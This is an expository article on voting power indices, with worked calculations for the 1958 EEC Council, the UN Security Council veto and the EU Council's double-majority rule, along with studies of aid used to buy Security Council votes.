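# Voting power indices in real institutions, and what they can say about leverage over AI

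## What does a voting power index measure?

A voting power index measures how often one member's vote decides the result, and is calculated from the voting body's rules. Scholars have calculated voting power in the UN Security Council, the Council of the European Union, the International Monetary Fund and the US Electoral College, mostly using the Shapley-Shubik or Banzhaf index. A few AI companies, governments and chip makers now make decisions that affect many other people, who would like to know which of these actors could change what the others do. Most of these actors never vote together, which may limit how well an index could answer that question with one number per actor.

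Voting power indices are needed because a voter's share of the votes can differ from its share of the power. Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, give a two-voter example. Voter A has 2 votes and voter B has 4. If a proposal needs 3 votes, B can pass anything alone, and A's vote makes no difference. If a proposal needs 5 votes, neither can pass anything without the other, so they have equal power even though B still has twice as many votes.

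### Voting games

A *voting game* is a list of voters plus a rule for which groups of them can pass a proposal. Usually the rule consists of *weights* (the number of votes each member casts) and a *quota* (the number of votes a proposal needs). A *winning coalition* is any group whose yes votes are enough to pass a proposal, whether or not its members have an alliance or agreement. Any rule qualifies if a proposal passes when everyone votes yes, fails when no one does, and never goes from passing to failing because it gains a supporter.

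Some rules fit this description but can't be written as a list of weights with a single quota. Napel's (2017) survey *Voting Power* mentions two of them, today's EU Council and the American system of House, Senate, Vice-President and President. Anyone comparing the members' power under these rules has to work from the winning coalitions.

The example of A and B shows the extreme positions a member can have. With a quota of 3, B is a *dictator*, who alone decides everything, and A is a *dummy*, whose vote never matters. With a quota of 5, both are *veto members*, each able to block any proposal. Vote shares can mislead just as badly in less extreme cases. Napel opens with a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two of them can pass a proposal and none can pass one alone, so the member with 15% is as powerful as the member with 48%.

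This happens because a member's weight counts toward the total in full or not at all. The effect is smaller in a very large body, where the ratio between two members' power usually approaches the ratio between their weights. It does not do so if one member keeps a large share of the votes. For example, a shareholder with 51% of the votes is a dictator under simple majority, however many others share the remaining 49%.

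### Two ways of counting

Both main indices start from the *swing*, a case in which one member's leaving turns a winning coalition into a losing one.

For the Banzhaf index, set one member *i* aside. Each of the other *n* − 1 members can be in a group or out of it, which makes 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible groupings. Some of these lose as they stand and win once *i* joins. They are *i*'s swings, and the index is their share of all the groupings:

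$$B_i = \frac{\text{number of swings of } i}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

This is also the chance that *i*'s vote decides the result if every other member votes by tossing a fair coin. If *i* tosses a coin too, it ends up on the winning side with probability ½ + ½*Bᵢ*. Even a dummy is on that side half the time by luck, which the index leaves out.

Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, interpret the Banzhaf index as the value of a vote in money. Suppose somebody will gain £1 million if a council passes a bill and lose £1 million if the council rejects it. He knows the voting rule but nothing about the members. If one of them offers to sell him their vote, the most he should pay, in millions of pounds, is that member's Banzhaf index.

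The Shapley-Shubik index is a count of orders. Imagine the members coming out in support of a proposal one at a time. The *pivotal member* is the one who first makes the group winning. Everyone who joins later is surplus. With *n* members there are *n*! possible orders (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), and the index is the share of them in which *i* is pivotal:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\text{orders in which } i \text{ is pivotal}}{n!} = \sum_{S} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}$$

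The sum runs over *i*'s swings. *S* is the group that has already joined, *s* is its size, *s*! is the number of orders in which its members could have arrived, and (*n* − *s* − 1)! is the number of orders in which the rest can follow. The two indices use the same list of swings but weight them differently. The Banzhaf index counts every swing equally. In the Shapley-Shubik index, a swing among five members has a weight of 1/5 if nobody or everybody else has already joined, but only 1/30 if two have. This difference in weighting has little effect in many small bodies but a very large one in the UN Security Council.

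The usual defence of considering the order in which members back a proposal, which Napel sets out, is that support often builds up gradually, starting with the keenest members. The pivotal member is then the least enthusiastic of those whose support the proposal needs, so the others must make concessions to that member.

Every order has exactly one pivotal member, so the Shapley-Shubik indices of all members add up to 1. Banzhaf indices generally do not, so many writers rescale them to add up to 1, which gives the *normalised* Banzhaf index. This rescaling loses information about how often a member can make a difference. If three members have one vote each, each has a Banzhaf index of 1/2 under majority rule, because the other two disagree half the time. Under unanimity the index falls to 1/4. The normalised index and the Shapley-Shubik index are both 1/3 under either rule, although a member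 can make a difference only half as often under unanimity.

What a relative index misses here is a property of the body as a whole, and the sociologist James Coleman proposed a measure for it. The *ability to act* is the share of all possible coalitions that are winning:

$$A = \frac{\text{number of winning coalitions}}{2^{\,n}}$$

If each voter tossed a coin, A and B would pass 50% of proposals with a quota of 3 and 25% with a quota of 5. Petróczy and Csató put the figure for today's EU Council at 13.2%.

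### Origins

The idea of measuring voting power has been forgotten and rediscovered more than once. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace it to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, who feared that the large states would vote as blocs and tried to work out how that would affect the small ones. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, gave the idea its first scientific treatment in 1946, with the newly founded United Nations in mind. He measured a voter's power by how far the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. Political scientists ignored his work for decades. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik took a game-theoretic approach in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). Their index is a special case of the Shapley value, which divides a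 joint gain among the parties by each one's average added contribution. They warned that the mathematics of a voting system can hide a bias that its designers neither suspected nor intended. In 1965 John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented Penrose's measure while arguing against weighted voting as a way for legislatures to comply with the Supreme Court's rulings on equal votes. Coleman did much the same in 1971, apparently unaware of Banzhaf's or Penrose's work. He objected to Shapley and Shubik's approach on the grounds that a legislature normally has no spoils to divide among the winners, and that its members want to control what it does.

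### Six states and seventeen votes

The Treaty of Rome created the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, and from 1958 the Community's Council of Ministers had six members. France, West Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. These numbers are small enough to calculate a voting power index by hand.

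Luxembourg's single vote could only matter if the other states' total were exactly 11, which is impossible because they all have an even number of votes. Luxembourg is therefore a dummy, and the rest of the calculation is easier if we leave it out and put it back at the end.

Among the other five states, a group can reach 12 votes in two ways. It can contain all three large states and either, both or neither of Belgium and the Netherlands, which makes four coalitions, or two large states and both Belgium and the Netherlands, which makes three. Adding Luxembourg to each of these seven gives seven more, for a total of fourteen winning coalitions. *Voting power*, a post on the mathematics blog Numbers and Shapes, lists all fourteen. The ability to act is 14/64, or 21.9%.

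France belongs to six of the seven coalitions and has a swing in five, because its departure would make them lose. The coalition of all five states would still win, with 12 of its 16 votes left. Belgium has a swing only in the three coalitions with two large states, since the three large states can win without it. Each coalition can form with or without Luxembourg, so these counts double, giving 10 swings for each large state, 6 each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and none for Luxembourg. Dividing a state's swings by 32, the number of groupings of the other five members, gives its Banzhaf index, and dividing them by 42, the total number of swings, gives the normalised index.

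The six states can line up in 720 orders, but these reduce to ten equally common patterns. Luxembourg's place in the line never changes who is pivotal, the three large states are interchangeable, and so are Belgium and the Netherlands. The list below shows each member by its number of votes, with the pivotal member in bold.

| A 4-vote state is pivotal | A 2-vote state is pivotal |
|---|---|
| 4, 4, **4**, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 2, **2**, 4 |
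| 4, 4, 2, **4**, 2 | 4, 2, 4, **2**, 4 |
| 4, 2, 4, **4**, 2 | 2, 4, 4, **2**, 4 |
| 4, 2, 2, **4**, 4 | |
| 2, 4, 4, **4**, 2 | |
| 2, 4, 2, **4**, 4 | |
| 2, 2, 4, **4**, 4 | |

The three large states share seven tenths of the pivotal positions, which is 23.3% each. Belgium and the Netherlands share three tenths, 15% each.

| Member | Share of votes | Swings | Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik |
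|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 23.5% | 10 | 31.3% | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 11.8% | 6 | 18.8% | 14.3% | 15.0% |
| Luxembourg | 5.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two indices nearly agree. Both give the large states a share of the power that is about their share of the votes. Both give Luxembourg no power, and almost all of the share that would match its vote goes to Belgium and the Netherlands. In the vote-selling story, a buyer should pay up to £312,500 for France's vote and nothing for Luxembourg's.

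Textbooks often use this example, but *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) corrects it. Twelve votes were enough only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive. Other weighted decisions also needed the support of at least four of the six states. France, West Germany and Italy had 12 votes between them but were only three states, so Luxembourg could be the fourth. Luxembourg therefore had one swing out of a possible 32 in these decisions, so it was not a dummy.

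### What the count leaves out

The calculations so far use only the treaty's voting rule. Scholars call the result *a priori voting power*. *A posteriori voting power* also takes the members' known positions into account. Felsenthal and Machover compare a priori power to equality before the law, which is real even though it does not make people equally successful. Coleman said in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), an early version of his paper, that an analysis of the rules cannot predict behaviour, though it is a useful input to a prediction. Critics have long disputed whether analysing the rules alone is good enough.

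The largest omission from a voting power index is members' preferences. A state that always wants what most of its partners want will nearly always get its way, while a state with unusual wishes will not, even if their indices are identical. The index also ignores how strongly members feel about an issue and any standing friendships between them. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg were already building an economic union, and the 2018 paper calculates the effect of their settling a common position by majority among themselves and then casting their 5 votes together. Luxembourg's Banzhaf index rises from 0 to 18.8%, the same as Belgium's, without any change to the treaty.

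The calculation also starts after a proposal has been made, so it ignores the influence of whoever made it. In 1958 the Commission usually made the proposals. It had no vote in the Council, but the six states could amend its proposals only by unanimity. An index of the Council's members correctly leaves out the Commission, but is therefore a poor guide to who shaped Community law.

The standard theory allows only yes and no votes, not abstentions. This is harmless in some bodies, but it misrepresents the voting rule in the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can abstain to let a resolution pass without supporting it. Researchers have built indices that include abstention as a third option, but they then have to decide how likely an abstention is, and Napel doubts that there is any compelling answer.

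Finally, the formula doesn't include money or threats. A minister who offers a loan in exchange for a vote, or whose government threatens to leave, has the same index as one who does neither. The Community's history has an example of such pressure. A transitional arrangement gave every state a veto until the end of 1965. That year France, with 4 votes out of 17, began to boycott the Council's meetings over farm prices, British membership and the European Parliament's budget powers. The crisis ended in 1966 with a compromise that Pierre Werner, Luxembourg's prime minister, proposed while chairing the meetings. If a decision touched a state's vital interests, the others would keep negotiating until everyone could accept it. In practice this gave each of the six an informal veto. Where it applied, only 1 of the 64 possible coalitions could pass a decision, instead of 14, and Luxembourg had as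 much voting power as France.

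## Why do the indices disagree so widely about the UN Security Council?

The UN Security Council can authorise wars and impose sanctions, and its five permanent members each have a veto. According to *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, 2026), a permanent member has about 100 times as much power as an elected one by the Shapley-Shubik index, 10 times as much by the Banzhaf index, and 2.5 times as much by the less common Deegan-Packel index. Critics and defenders of the veto can therefore each choose an index that helps their case.

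### Counting the coalitions

The Council has 15 members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the UN General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Except on procedural matters, a resolution needs nine yes votes and fails if any permanent member votes no. If we ignore abstention for now, each permanent member either votes yes or vetoes, so a winning coalition contains all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones.

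Of the 1,024 possible groups of elected members, 176 have three members or fewer, too few to pass a resolution. That leaves 848 winning coalitions out of 32,768, so the Council's ability to act is 2.6%, compared with 21.9% for the six-member Council of Ministers of 1958.

A permanent member has a swing in all 848 winning coalitions. An elected member has a swing only when all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members are in favour, which can happen in 84 ways. Dividing these counts by the 16,384 possible groupings of the other 14 members gives a Banzhaf index of 5.2% for a permanent member and 0.5% for an elected member.

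A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the probability that it is pivotal when the 15 members are put in a random order. An elected member can be pivotal only in ninth place, and only if all five permanent members are among the first eight. Otherwise, the last permanent member to arrive is pivotal. All five are among the first eight in 56 of the 3,003 ways to assign five of the 15 places to the permanent members. So the elected members are pivotal in 1.9% of orders, or 0.19% each, and the permanent members share the other 98.1%.

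The Deegan-Packel index, which John Deegan and Edward Packel proposed in 1978, counts only winning coalitions that would lose if any one member left. It treats them all as equally likely and divides each one's power equally among its members. In the Security Council, each of these coalitions consists of the five permanent members and four elected ones. A permanent member is in all of them and gets a ninth of the power, while an elected member is in 40% of them.

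| Index | Permanent member | Elected member | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 5.2% | 0.51% | 10 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 16.7% | 1.65% | 10 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 19.6% | 0.19% | 105 |
| Deegan-Packel | 11.1% | 4.4% | 2.5 |

When Shapley and Shubik published their index in 1954, the Council had 11 members and needed seven yes votes. The index gave the permanent members 98.7% of the power. The Council grew to 15 in 1965, which raised the elected members' joint share from 1.3% to 1.9%. But ten countries now divide that share instead of six, so each has slightly less than before.

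### Coin tosses or a shared probability

The American mathematician Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices can both be read as a member's chance of casting the deciding vote. They differ in what they assume about the other members. In Straffin's *independence* model, everyone else tosses a coin, and the result is the Banzhaf index. In his *homogeneity* model, all members have the same probability *p* of voting yes to a given proposal, and *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A popular proposal has a high *p* and an unpopular one a low *p*. If *s* particular members must vote yes and the other *n* − *s* − 1 must vote no for your vote to be decisive, the chance of this, averaged over all values of *p*, is

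$$\int_0^1 p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s-1}\,dp = \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}$$

This is exactly the weight that the Shapley-Shubik index gives to a swing.

The two models give very different results for the Security Council because an elected member's vote hardly ever matters on a popular proposal, while a veto matters more as proposals become more popular. The table shows each member's chance of deciding the result at four values of *p*.

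| Each member's chance of voting yes | Permanent member decides | Elected member decides | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.28% | 0.065% | 4 |
| 50% | 5.2% | 0.51% | 10 |
| 70% | 23.8% | 0.35% | 67 |
| 90% | 65.6% | 0.004% | 18,000 |

The Banzhaf index is the 50% row, while the Shapley-Shubik index is the average over all values of *p*. For permanent members, most of that average comes from popular proposals. An elected member's chance of casting the deciding vote is at most 0.6%, whatever the value of *p*.

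The Council's recent record is much closer to the homogeneity model than to coin tosses. According to *UN Security Council*, an article by the international civil society alliance CIVICUS, the Council adopted 44 resolutions in 2025, 61.4% of them unanimously. If members tossed coins, only one in 848 of the resolutions that passed would be unanimous, compared with 38% if members shared the same probability of voting yes. But diplomats negotiate a text before they vote on it and often drop drafts that would fail, so some of this unanimity comes from bargaining rather than from similar opinions. The record is a good reason not to predict Council votes with coin tosses, but a weaker reason to prefer the Shapley-Shubik index as a measure of the voting rule itself, since the coin toss was only meant to represent ignorance of what the members want.

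### Influence or a share of a prize

In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2000) argue that the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices reflect different notions of power. They hold that the Banzhaf index measures *influence*, a member's ability to affect whether a proposal passes, while the Shapley-Shubik and Deegan-Packel indices attempt to measure a member's expected share of a *prize* that the winners divide among themselves. In the first case, members vote on the merits of a proposal, and each gains or loses from its passage regardless of how they voted. In the second, members bargain over their votes and make binding agreements, which is impossible if the voting is secret.

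Felsenthal and Machover also don't accept members joining in a random order as a serious model of how coalitions form. Shapley and Shubik themselves called it "just a convenient conceptual device". Felsenthal and Machover think the only good argument for the Shapley-Shubik index is that the Shapley value follows from a few plausible conditions on how to divide a prize.

This distinction helps, but it can't fully explain the disagreement, because the ratios of 105 and 2.5 both come from prize indices. The two indices differ in how they treat a member whom nobody can replace. The Deegan-Packel index divides a coalition's power equally, so within a coalition France gets no more than an elected member whom six others could replace. Real bargainers would probably play the ten elected members off against one another and give them less. The Shapley-Shubik index assigns the permanent members much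 more power because they are irreplaceable.

The Security Council may not have a prize to divide. A ceasefire or an embargo affects countries whether or not they voted for it, which is a reason to prefer the Banzhaf index. The Council has no aid budget to share out, but governments can pay for votes with money from elsewhere, and economists have looked for evidence that they do.

### What an elected member's vote is worth

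Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, found that developing countries received 59% more American aid while they were on the Council. They compared each country's aid during its time on the Council with its aid at other times, allowing for worldwide changes from year to year and for regional trends. Their data covered American aid from 1946 to 2001 and UN aid from 1960 to 2001. UN aid rose by 8%, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The results are evidence that someone pays for elected members' votes. The paper also mentions the opposing argument, based on Shapley-Shubik figures by the political scientist Barry O'Neill, that the elected members together have less than 2% of the power, so there is little reason to pay for their votes.

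American aid to a country was no higher than usual in the year before its election to the council. It rose in the election year, was highest in the second year of the term, and then fell back. This timing makes it unlikely that the country's growing importance, rather than vote buying, explains both the seat and the extra aid.

Kuziemko and Werker also sorted the years into three groups by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. Members got no extra American aid in the quietest years, but nearly 170% more in the busiest, along with 53% more UN aid. Countries start campaigning for seats years in advance, so they could hardly have timed their terms to coincide with a crisis. This contrast is better evidence than the 59% average, which is significant only at the 10% level.

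*Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) studied loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where the United States and its allies hold a large share of the votes. The data cover 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. Countries were in an IMF programme in 34% of their years as elected members of the Council and 28% of their other years. The gap was more than 10 percentage points among low- and middle-income countries. Comparing each country only with itself in other years reduces the overall effect to about 4 points. Elected members' programmes also had fewer conditions, but their loans were no larger. The same researchers found a similar pattern at the World Bank, where elected members got more projects but not bigger ones. Unlike American aid, IMF lending to elected members was not noticeably higher in years when the Council was in the news.

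Neither paper includes the members' votes in its statistical analysis. A later working paper, *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, analyzes Council votes from 1960 to 2015. Governments that voted with the United States were rewarded with American aid or IMF loans, and those that voted against it were not. The paper's explanation is that American leaders give aid openly to countries their public likes and reward the others through the IMF.

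Council members can also be punished for their votes. When Yemen voted against the use of force against Iraq in 1990, US Secretary of State James Baker sent its ambassador a note calling this "the most expensive vote you have ever cast". The United States then cut off $70 million in aid to Yemen, which got no IMF programme for six years.

These findings don't refute the Banzhaf index, because the price of a vote also depends on how much the buyer cares about the result. In the vote-selling story, a buyer with $3 billion at stake should pay up to $15 million for an elected member's vote, even though that member's index is only 0.51%. The stakes can be that high, since a war can easily cost more than $3 billion. The average country in Kuziemko and Werker's American data received about $26 million a year, so the 59% increase they found is also about $15 million.

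Buyers also know more than the index assumes. If all five permanent members have already agreed to a resolution and the other nine elected members are each independently as likely to vote for it as against it, an elected member has an 84 in 512 chance (16.4%) of deciding the result. This a posteriori figure is 32 times the a priori one.

This kind of calculation still can't explain why governments pay for votes they don't need. Dreher and colleagues suggest two reasons: insurance against a member changing sides, and legitimacy, because a resolution that passes 15–0 is more persuasive to voters and legislators than one that passes 9–0. If a government wants unanimity, the nine-vote rule is the wrong one to analyse, because all 15 members matter equally.

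Iraq in 2003 supports the legitimacy explanation. The United States reportedly promised elected members rich rewards for supporting a resolution that would authorise the invasion. The search for votes continued for several days after President Jacques Chirac said France would vote no. By then no elected member's vote could have made the resolution pass, so anyone still seeking those votes wanted them for another reason. I think the studies as a whole show that an index near zero is a poor guide to what a vote will sell for, but they provide little evidence about the ratio between permanent and elected members. China is the only permanent member that might have counted as an aid recipient, and Kuziemko and Werker left it out.

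### Abstention

So far we have assumed that a permanent member must either vote yes or veto. In practice, it can also abstain without blocking a resolution. The UN Charter seems to require every permanent member to vote yes, since it calls for nine yes votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", but the Council has long treated an abstention as concurring. In November 2025, for example, the Council removed Syria's transitional president from a sanctions list while China abstained, and approved an international body to govern Gaza while China and Russia abstained.

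Gould and Rablen (2017), in *Reform of the United Nations Security Council*, argue that a permanent member is only about twice as powerful as an elected one, rather than ten times, once abstention is treated properly. Abstention narrows the gap because a permanent member who doesn't support a resolution may still let it through. It also leaves fewer yes votes, so the ninth is more often in doubt, and elected members can supply that vote just as permanent members can.

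The size of the correction depends on how often members abstain. The earlier *Equitable representation in councils* (Gould and Rablen, 2016) gives a ratio of about 2 if members are equally likely to vote yes, vote no or abstain, 3.3 if they abstain one time in six, and 10 if they never abstain. The 2017 paper quotes a figure from O'Neill that members abstain about 2% of the time. At that rate the 2016 method gives a ratio of about 8, so ignoring abstention misdescribes the Council's rule but doesn't distort the Banzhaf ratio much.

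These ratios compare countries that are on the Council at the same time, but most countries rarely are. Gould and Rablen estimated how often each country would hold a seat and worked out what would give every person in the world equal influence. By that standard, the United Kingdom has about 21 times too much power and China, with its far larger population, about 4 times. China could fairly keep its veto if it sat on the Council for 24 years out of 100, the United States for 12, and Britain and France for 6 each.

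### Acting without the Council

Each index gives all five permanent members the same score, but some can act without the Council's approval more easily than others. Erik Voeten modelled this difference in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001). An *outside option* is what a party gets if it reaches no agreement. He argued that a veto is worth less when the country that wants a resolution could credibly act alone or with its allies.

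Suppose governments disagree about how large an intervention should be, on a scale from 0 (none) to 10. The United States wants 10 and Russia wants 2. If a veto means nothing happens, Russia will accept anything up to 4, because 4 is as far from 2 as 0 is. Now suppose the United States can carry out an intervention of size 8 without the Council. A veto now leads to 8 instead of 0, so Russia will accept anything up to 8. The United States still prefers to have the Council's approval, which brings legitimacy and help with the costs, so it can propose 8 and get Russia's consent. Russia has the same veto and the same index in both cases, but it gets far less of what it wants in the second.

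This works only if the threat is credible. If acting alone would be worse for the United States than not acting, Russia can veto as if there were no outside option. Gould and Rablen note that governments have sometimes been willing to act without the Council's authorisation. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, and the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003.

In January 2026, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the Council held an emergency meeting but passed no resolution. The United States had not needed the Council's permission to act, and it could veto any resolution condemning it. Russia has been in the same position since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. A permanent member can't use its veto to stop another from acting alone, but it can reliably block Council action against itself.

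The five permanent members have the same veto power but use it differently. They cast eight vetoes in 2024, the most since 1986, and four in 2025, according to CIVICUS. The United States cast two of those four, on Gaza, and Russia cast the other two, on Ukraine. France and the United Kingdom have not cast a veto since 1989.

However, a count of vetoes doesn't measure power either. The United States cast no vetoes before 1970 because it could usually persuade enough other members to withhold their votes, which shows that those members' votes mattered. The threat of a veto may also be enough to change a resolution. In 2004 a draft resolution on children in war drew on a list of conflicts that included Chechnya and Northern Ireland. Russia and the United Kingdom objected, the wording changed from "armed conflicts" to "situations of concern", and the Council adopted the resolution unanimously.

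### A veto that needs two votes

Under one proposed reform, a veto would require at least two permanent members to vote against a resolution. Italy, several other countries and the African Union have supported weakening the veto in ways like this. If we again ignore abstention, a winning coalition would need nine members, including at least four permanent ones. The 848 coalitions that win today would still win, and so would 3,190 others that lack one permanent member. The ability to act would rise from 2.6% to 12.3%.

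| Index | Ratio today | Ratio with a two-vote veto |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | 105 | 10.6 |
| Banzhaf | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Deegan-Packel | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The indices still disagree about the size of the gap, but all three show it narrowing. The Banzhaf index would rise for both kinds of member, from 5.2% to 16.9% for a permanent member and from 0.5% to 4.4% for an elected one. Today a permanent member's vote usually makes no difference because another permanent member has already blocked the proposal. That would happen less often if one no vote were not enough. But a permanent member could no longer be certain of blocking a resolution, because it would be indispensable to 68% of winning coalitions, rather than all of them.

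Gould and Rablen take abstention into account and estimate that the two-vote veto would raise the chance of a resolution passing from 1% to 2.21%. Of the eight changes to the Council's rules they studied, it was the only one that made decisions both easier and more equitable. Giving eleven members a veto, as the African Union proposed in 2005, would reduce the chance of passing to 0.2%. But changing the veto means amending the Charter, which requires a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members. Any one of the five could therefore block the two-vote veto.

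## How were the indices used in the argument over EU Council votes?

The Council of the European Union, where one minister per member state votes on EU laws, has changed its voting rule at almost every enlargement, while the UN Security Council has changed its rule once. Each time the EU rule changed, governments argued about who gained. Voting power scholars proposed a rule of their own, which Poland took to a summit in 2007.

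### From Rome to Nice

Until 2014, each state had a number of votes that the governments had negotiated. In *From Rome to Lisbon and Beyond*, Antonakakis, Badinger and Reuter (2014) calculated the Council's ability to act under each set of weights.

| Period | Members | Votes needed | Ability to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–72 | 6 | 12 of 17 | 21.9% |
| 1973–80 | 9 | 41 of 58 | 14.7% |
| 1981–85 | 10 | 45 of 63 | 13.7% |
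| 1986–94 | 12 | 54 of 76 | 9.8% |
| 1995–April 2004 | 15 | 62 of 87 | 7.8% |
| May–October 2004 | 25 | 88 of 124 | 3.5% |
| November 2004–2006 | 25 | 232 of 321 | 3.6% |
| 2007–June 2013 | 27 | 255 of 345 | 2.0% |

The quota stayed between 70% and 74% of the votes throughout, so the fall comes mainly from the growth in membership. If six members each vote by coin toss, the yes votes will quite often reach 71% of the total, but with 27 members the yes share is nearly always closer to half.

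Luxembourg was a dummy on Commission proposals until 1972 and got a second vote in 1973. When Greece joined in 1981, Luxembourg's Banzhaf index rose from 2.0% to 5.1%, although it still had 2 votes and its share of the total fell slightly. It now had exactly the same power as Denmark and Ireland, which had 3 votes each. The other seven states had 10 or 5 votes each, so their yes votes always came to a multiple of five. The three small states could therefore affect the outcome only when the other seven supplied 40 of the 45 votes needed. Any two of the small states could supply the missing 5 votes, but none could do so alone.

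The Treaty of Nice, signed in 2001, gave 29 votes each to Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom. Spain and Poland got 27 each, though each had about half of Germany's population. The treaty also required a majority of states to be in favour, and let any state demand a check that the supporters represented 62% of the EU's population. These two conditions had almost no effect. Antonakakis and colleagues found that the ability to act was 2.03% with or without the population check, because nearly every coalition with enough votes also had enough people.

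### The double majority

In 2003 a convention drafting a constitution for the EU proposed abolishing the negotiated votes. A law would instead need the support of half the states, representing 60% of the population. In *Voting in the European Union* (2004), the Polish physicist Karol Życzkowski and mathematician Wojciech Słomczyński compared this draft with the Nice rule. They reported that the largest and smallest states would gain power and those in between would lose it, Spain and Poland most of all. If Germany, France, Belgium and Luxembourg voted as a bloc, their joint power would rise from 14.9% to 31.2%.

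A summit in Brussels broke down over this question in December 2003. The Constitutional Treaty of 2004 raised the thresholds to 55% of the states and 65% of the population. French and Dutch voters rejected that treaty in 2005, but the Lisbon Treaty kept its voting rule, which took effect in November 2014.

Petróczy and Csató write today's rule as a combination of three voting games:

- In *v*₁, each state's weight is its population, and the quota is 65% of the EU's population.
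- In *v*₂, each state has one vote, and the quota is 15 of the 27 states.
- In *v*₃, each state has one vote, and the quota is 24.

A coalition passes a proposal if it wins both of the first two games, or if it wins the third:

$$v = (v_1 \wedge v_2) \vee v_3$$

The third game comes from a clause that a blocking minority must include at least four states. If 24 states are in favour, only three can be against, and three can't block a proposal however many people they represent. Germany, France and Italy together have 47% of the population and still need a fourth state to block a proposal.

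The clause changes the result for only 21 of the 134 million possible coalitions, so Petróczy and Csató leave it out of their calculations. It may matter more in practice, because in 14 of those 21 cases the three opponents include both Germany and France, whose governments often act together.

### Did the new rule favour large states?

The Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices had given similar results under the negotiated weights, but they did not under the double majority. Paterson (2007), in *Voting Power Derives from the Poll Distribution*, calculated both indices for a Council of 27 that still included the United Kingdom.

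| State | Share of population | Shapley-Shubik, Nice | Shapley-Shubik, double majority | Normalised Banzhaf, Nice | Normalised Banzhaf, double majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 17.1% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 7.8% | 11.9% |
| France | 12.3% | 8.7% | 10.9% | 7.8% | 8.7% |
| Poland | 7.9% | 8.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Czech Republic | 2.1% | 3.4% | 2.3% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Malta | 0.08% | 0.83% | 0.75% | 0.94% | 1.58% |

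Germany gains power and Poland loses it on both indices, but Germany's gain is almost twice as large on the Shapley-Shubik index. Malta's power falls by a tenth on one index and rises by two thirds on the other.

This is because Malta matters almost entirely as one of the 15 states a proposal needs, and hardly at all for its population. If every state tosses a coin, typically 13 or 14 of the 27 will be in favour, so a proposal will often be close to the 15 it needs. The Shapley-Shubik index gives more weight than coin tossing does to popular proposals. A proposal that about two thirds of the states support will usually have more than 15 states, and the doubt is whether those states have 65% of the population.

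Paterson also summarised each distribution in one number, which is 0% if all states have equal power and 100% if each state's power matches its share of the population. For a Council of 25, the change from Nice to the Constitutional Treaty raised this number from 57% to 73% by the Shapley-Shubik index and lowered it from 49% to 41% by the Banzhaf index. The two indices therefore gave opposite answers on whether the treaty moved power towards the large states.

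He thought it necessary to choose between the two indices, and dismissed Felsenthal and Machover's view that they measure different kinds of power. Like Straffin, he traced the disagreement between the indices to what each assumes about the other members, but he described those assumptions in terms of how many members vote yes. The Shapley-Shubik index treats every number from none to all as equally likely, while the other index treats each vote as a coin toss, so the number tends to be close to half.

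Paterson could compare that difference with real votes. In a referendum with 5 million voters, coin tosses would put 95% of results between 49.96% and 50.04%, but actual results don't cluster this closely around 50%. In a Council of 25, coin tosses would almost always leave at least five states on the losing side, whereas the real Council negotiates until most members agree. He therefore rejected the Banzhaf index.

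He also rejected Coleman's ability to act, which counts all coalitions equally and so makes the same assumption. When he averaged over the number of yes votes instead, the share of proposals that passed rose from 3.6% to 29.2% under the Nice rule with 25 members, and from 22.5% to 39% under the convention's draft. He concluded that fears of a paralysed Council, a main argument for the double majority, were greatly exaggerated.

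As in the Security Council, some of the agreement comes from bargaining before the vote, so Paterson's evidence is stronger as an argument against describing voters as coin tosses than as a reason to prefer one index for judging a rule. He also noted that people close to the negotiations saw a large shift of power, which matches the Shapley-Shubik result, but he granted that their impression might have no scientific value.

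### The square-root law

Życzkowski and Słomczyński had a different objection, that neither rule gave citizens of different countries equal influence. Their argument starts from Penrose's 1946 work. A citizen affects a Council vote only through a minister, who casts the country's whole vote one way. The citizen's power is therefore the chance that the citizen decides the majority at home multiplied by the chance that the country decides the result in the Council.

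Suppose a country has *N* voters, an odd number, and everyone tosses a coin. One voter decides the result only if the others split exactly in half. The chance of this is

$$\binom{N-1}{(N-1)/2}\,\frac{1}{2^{N-1}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}}$$

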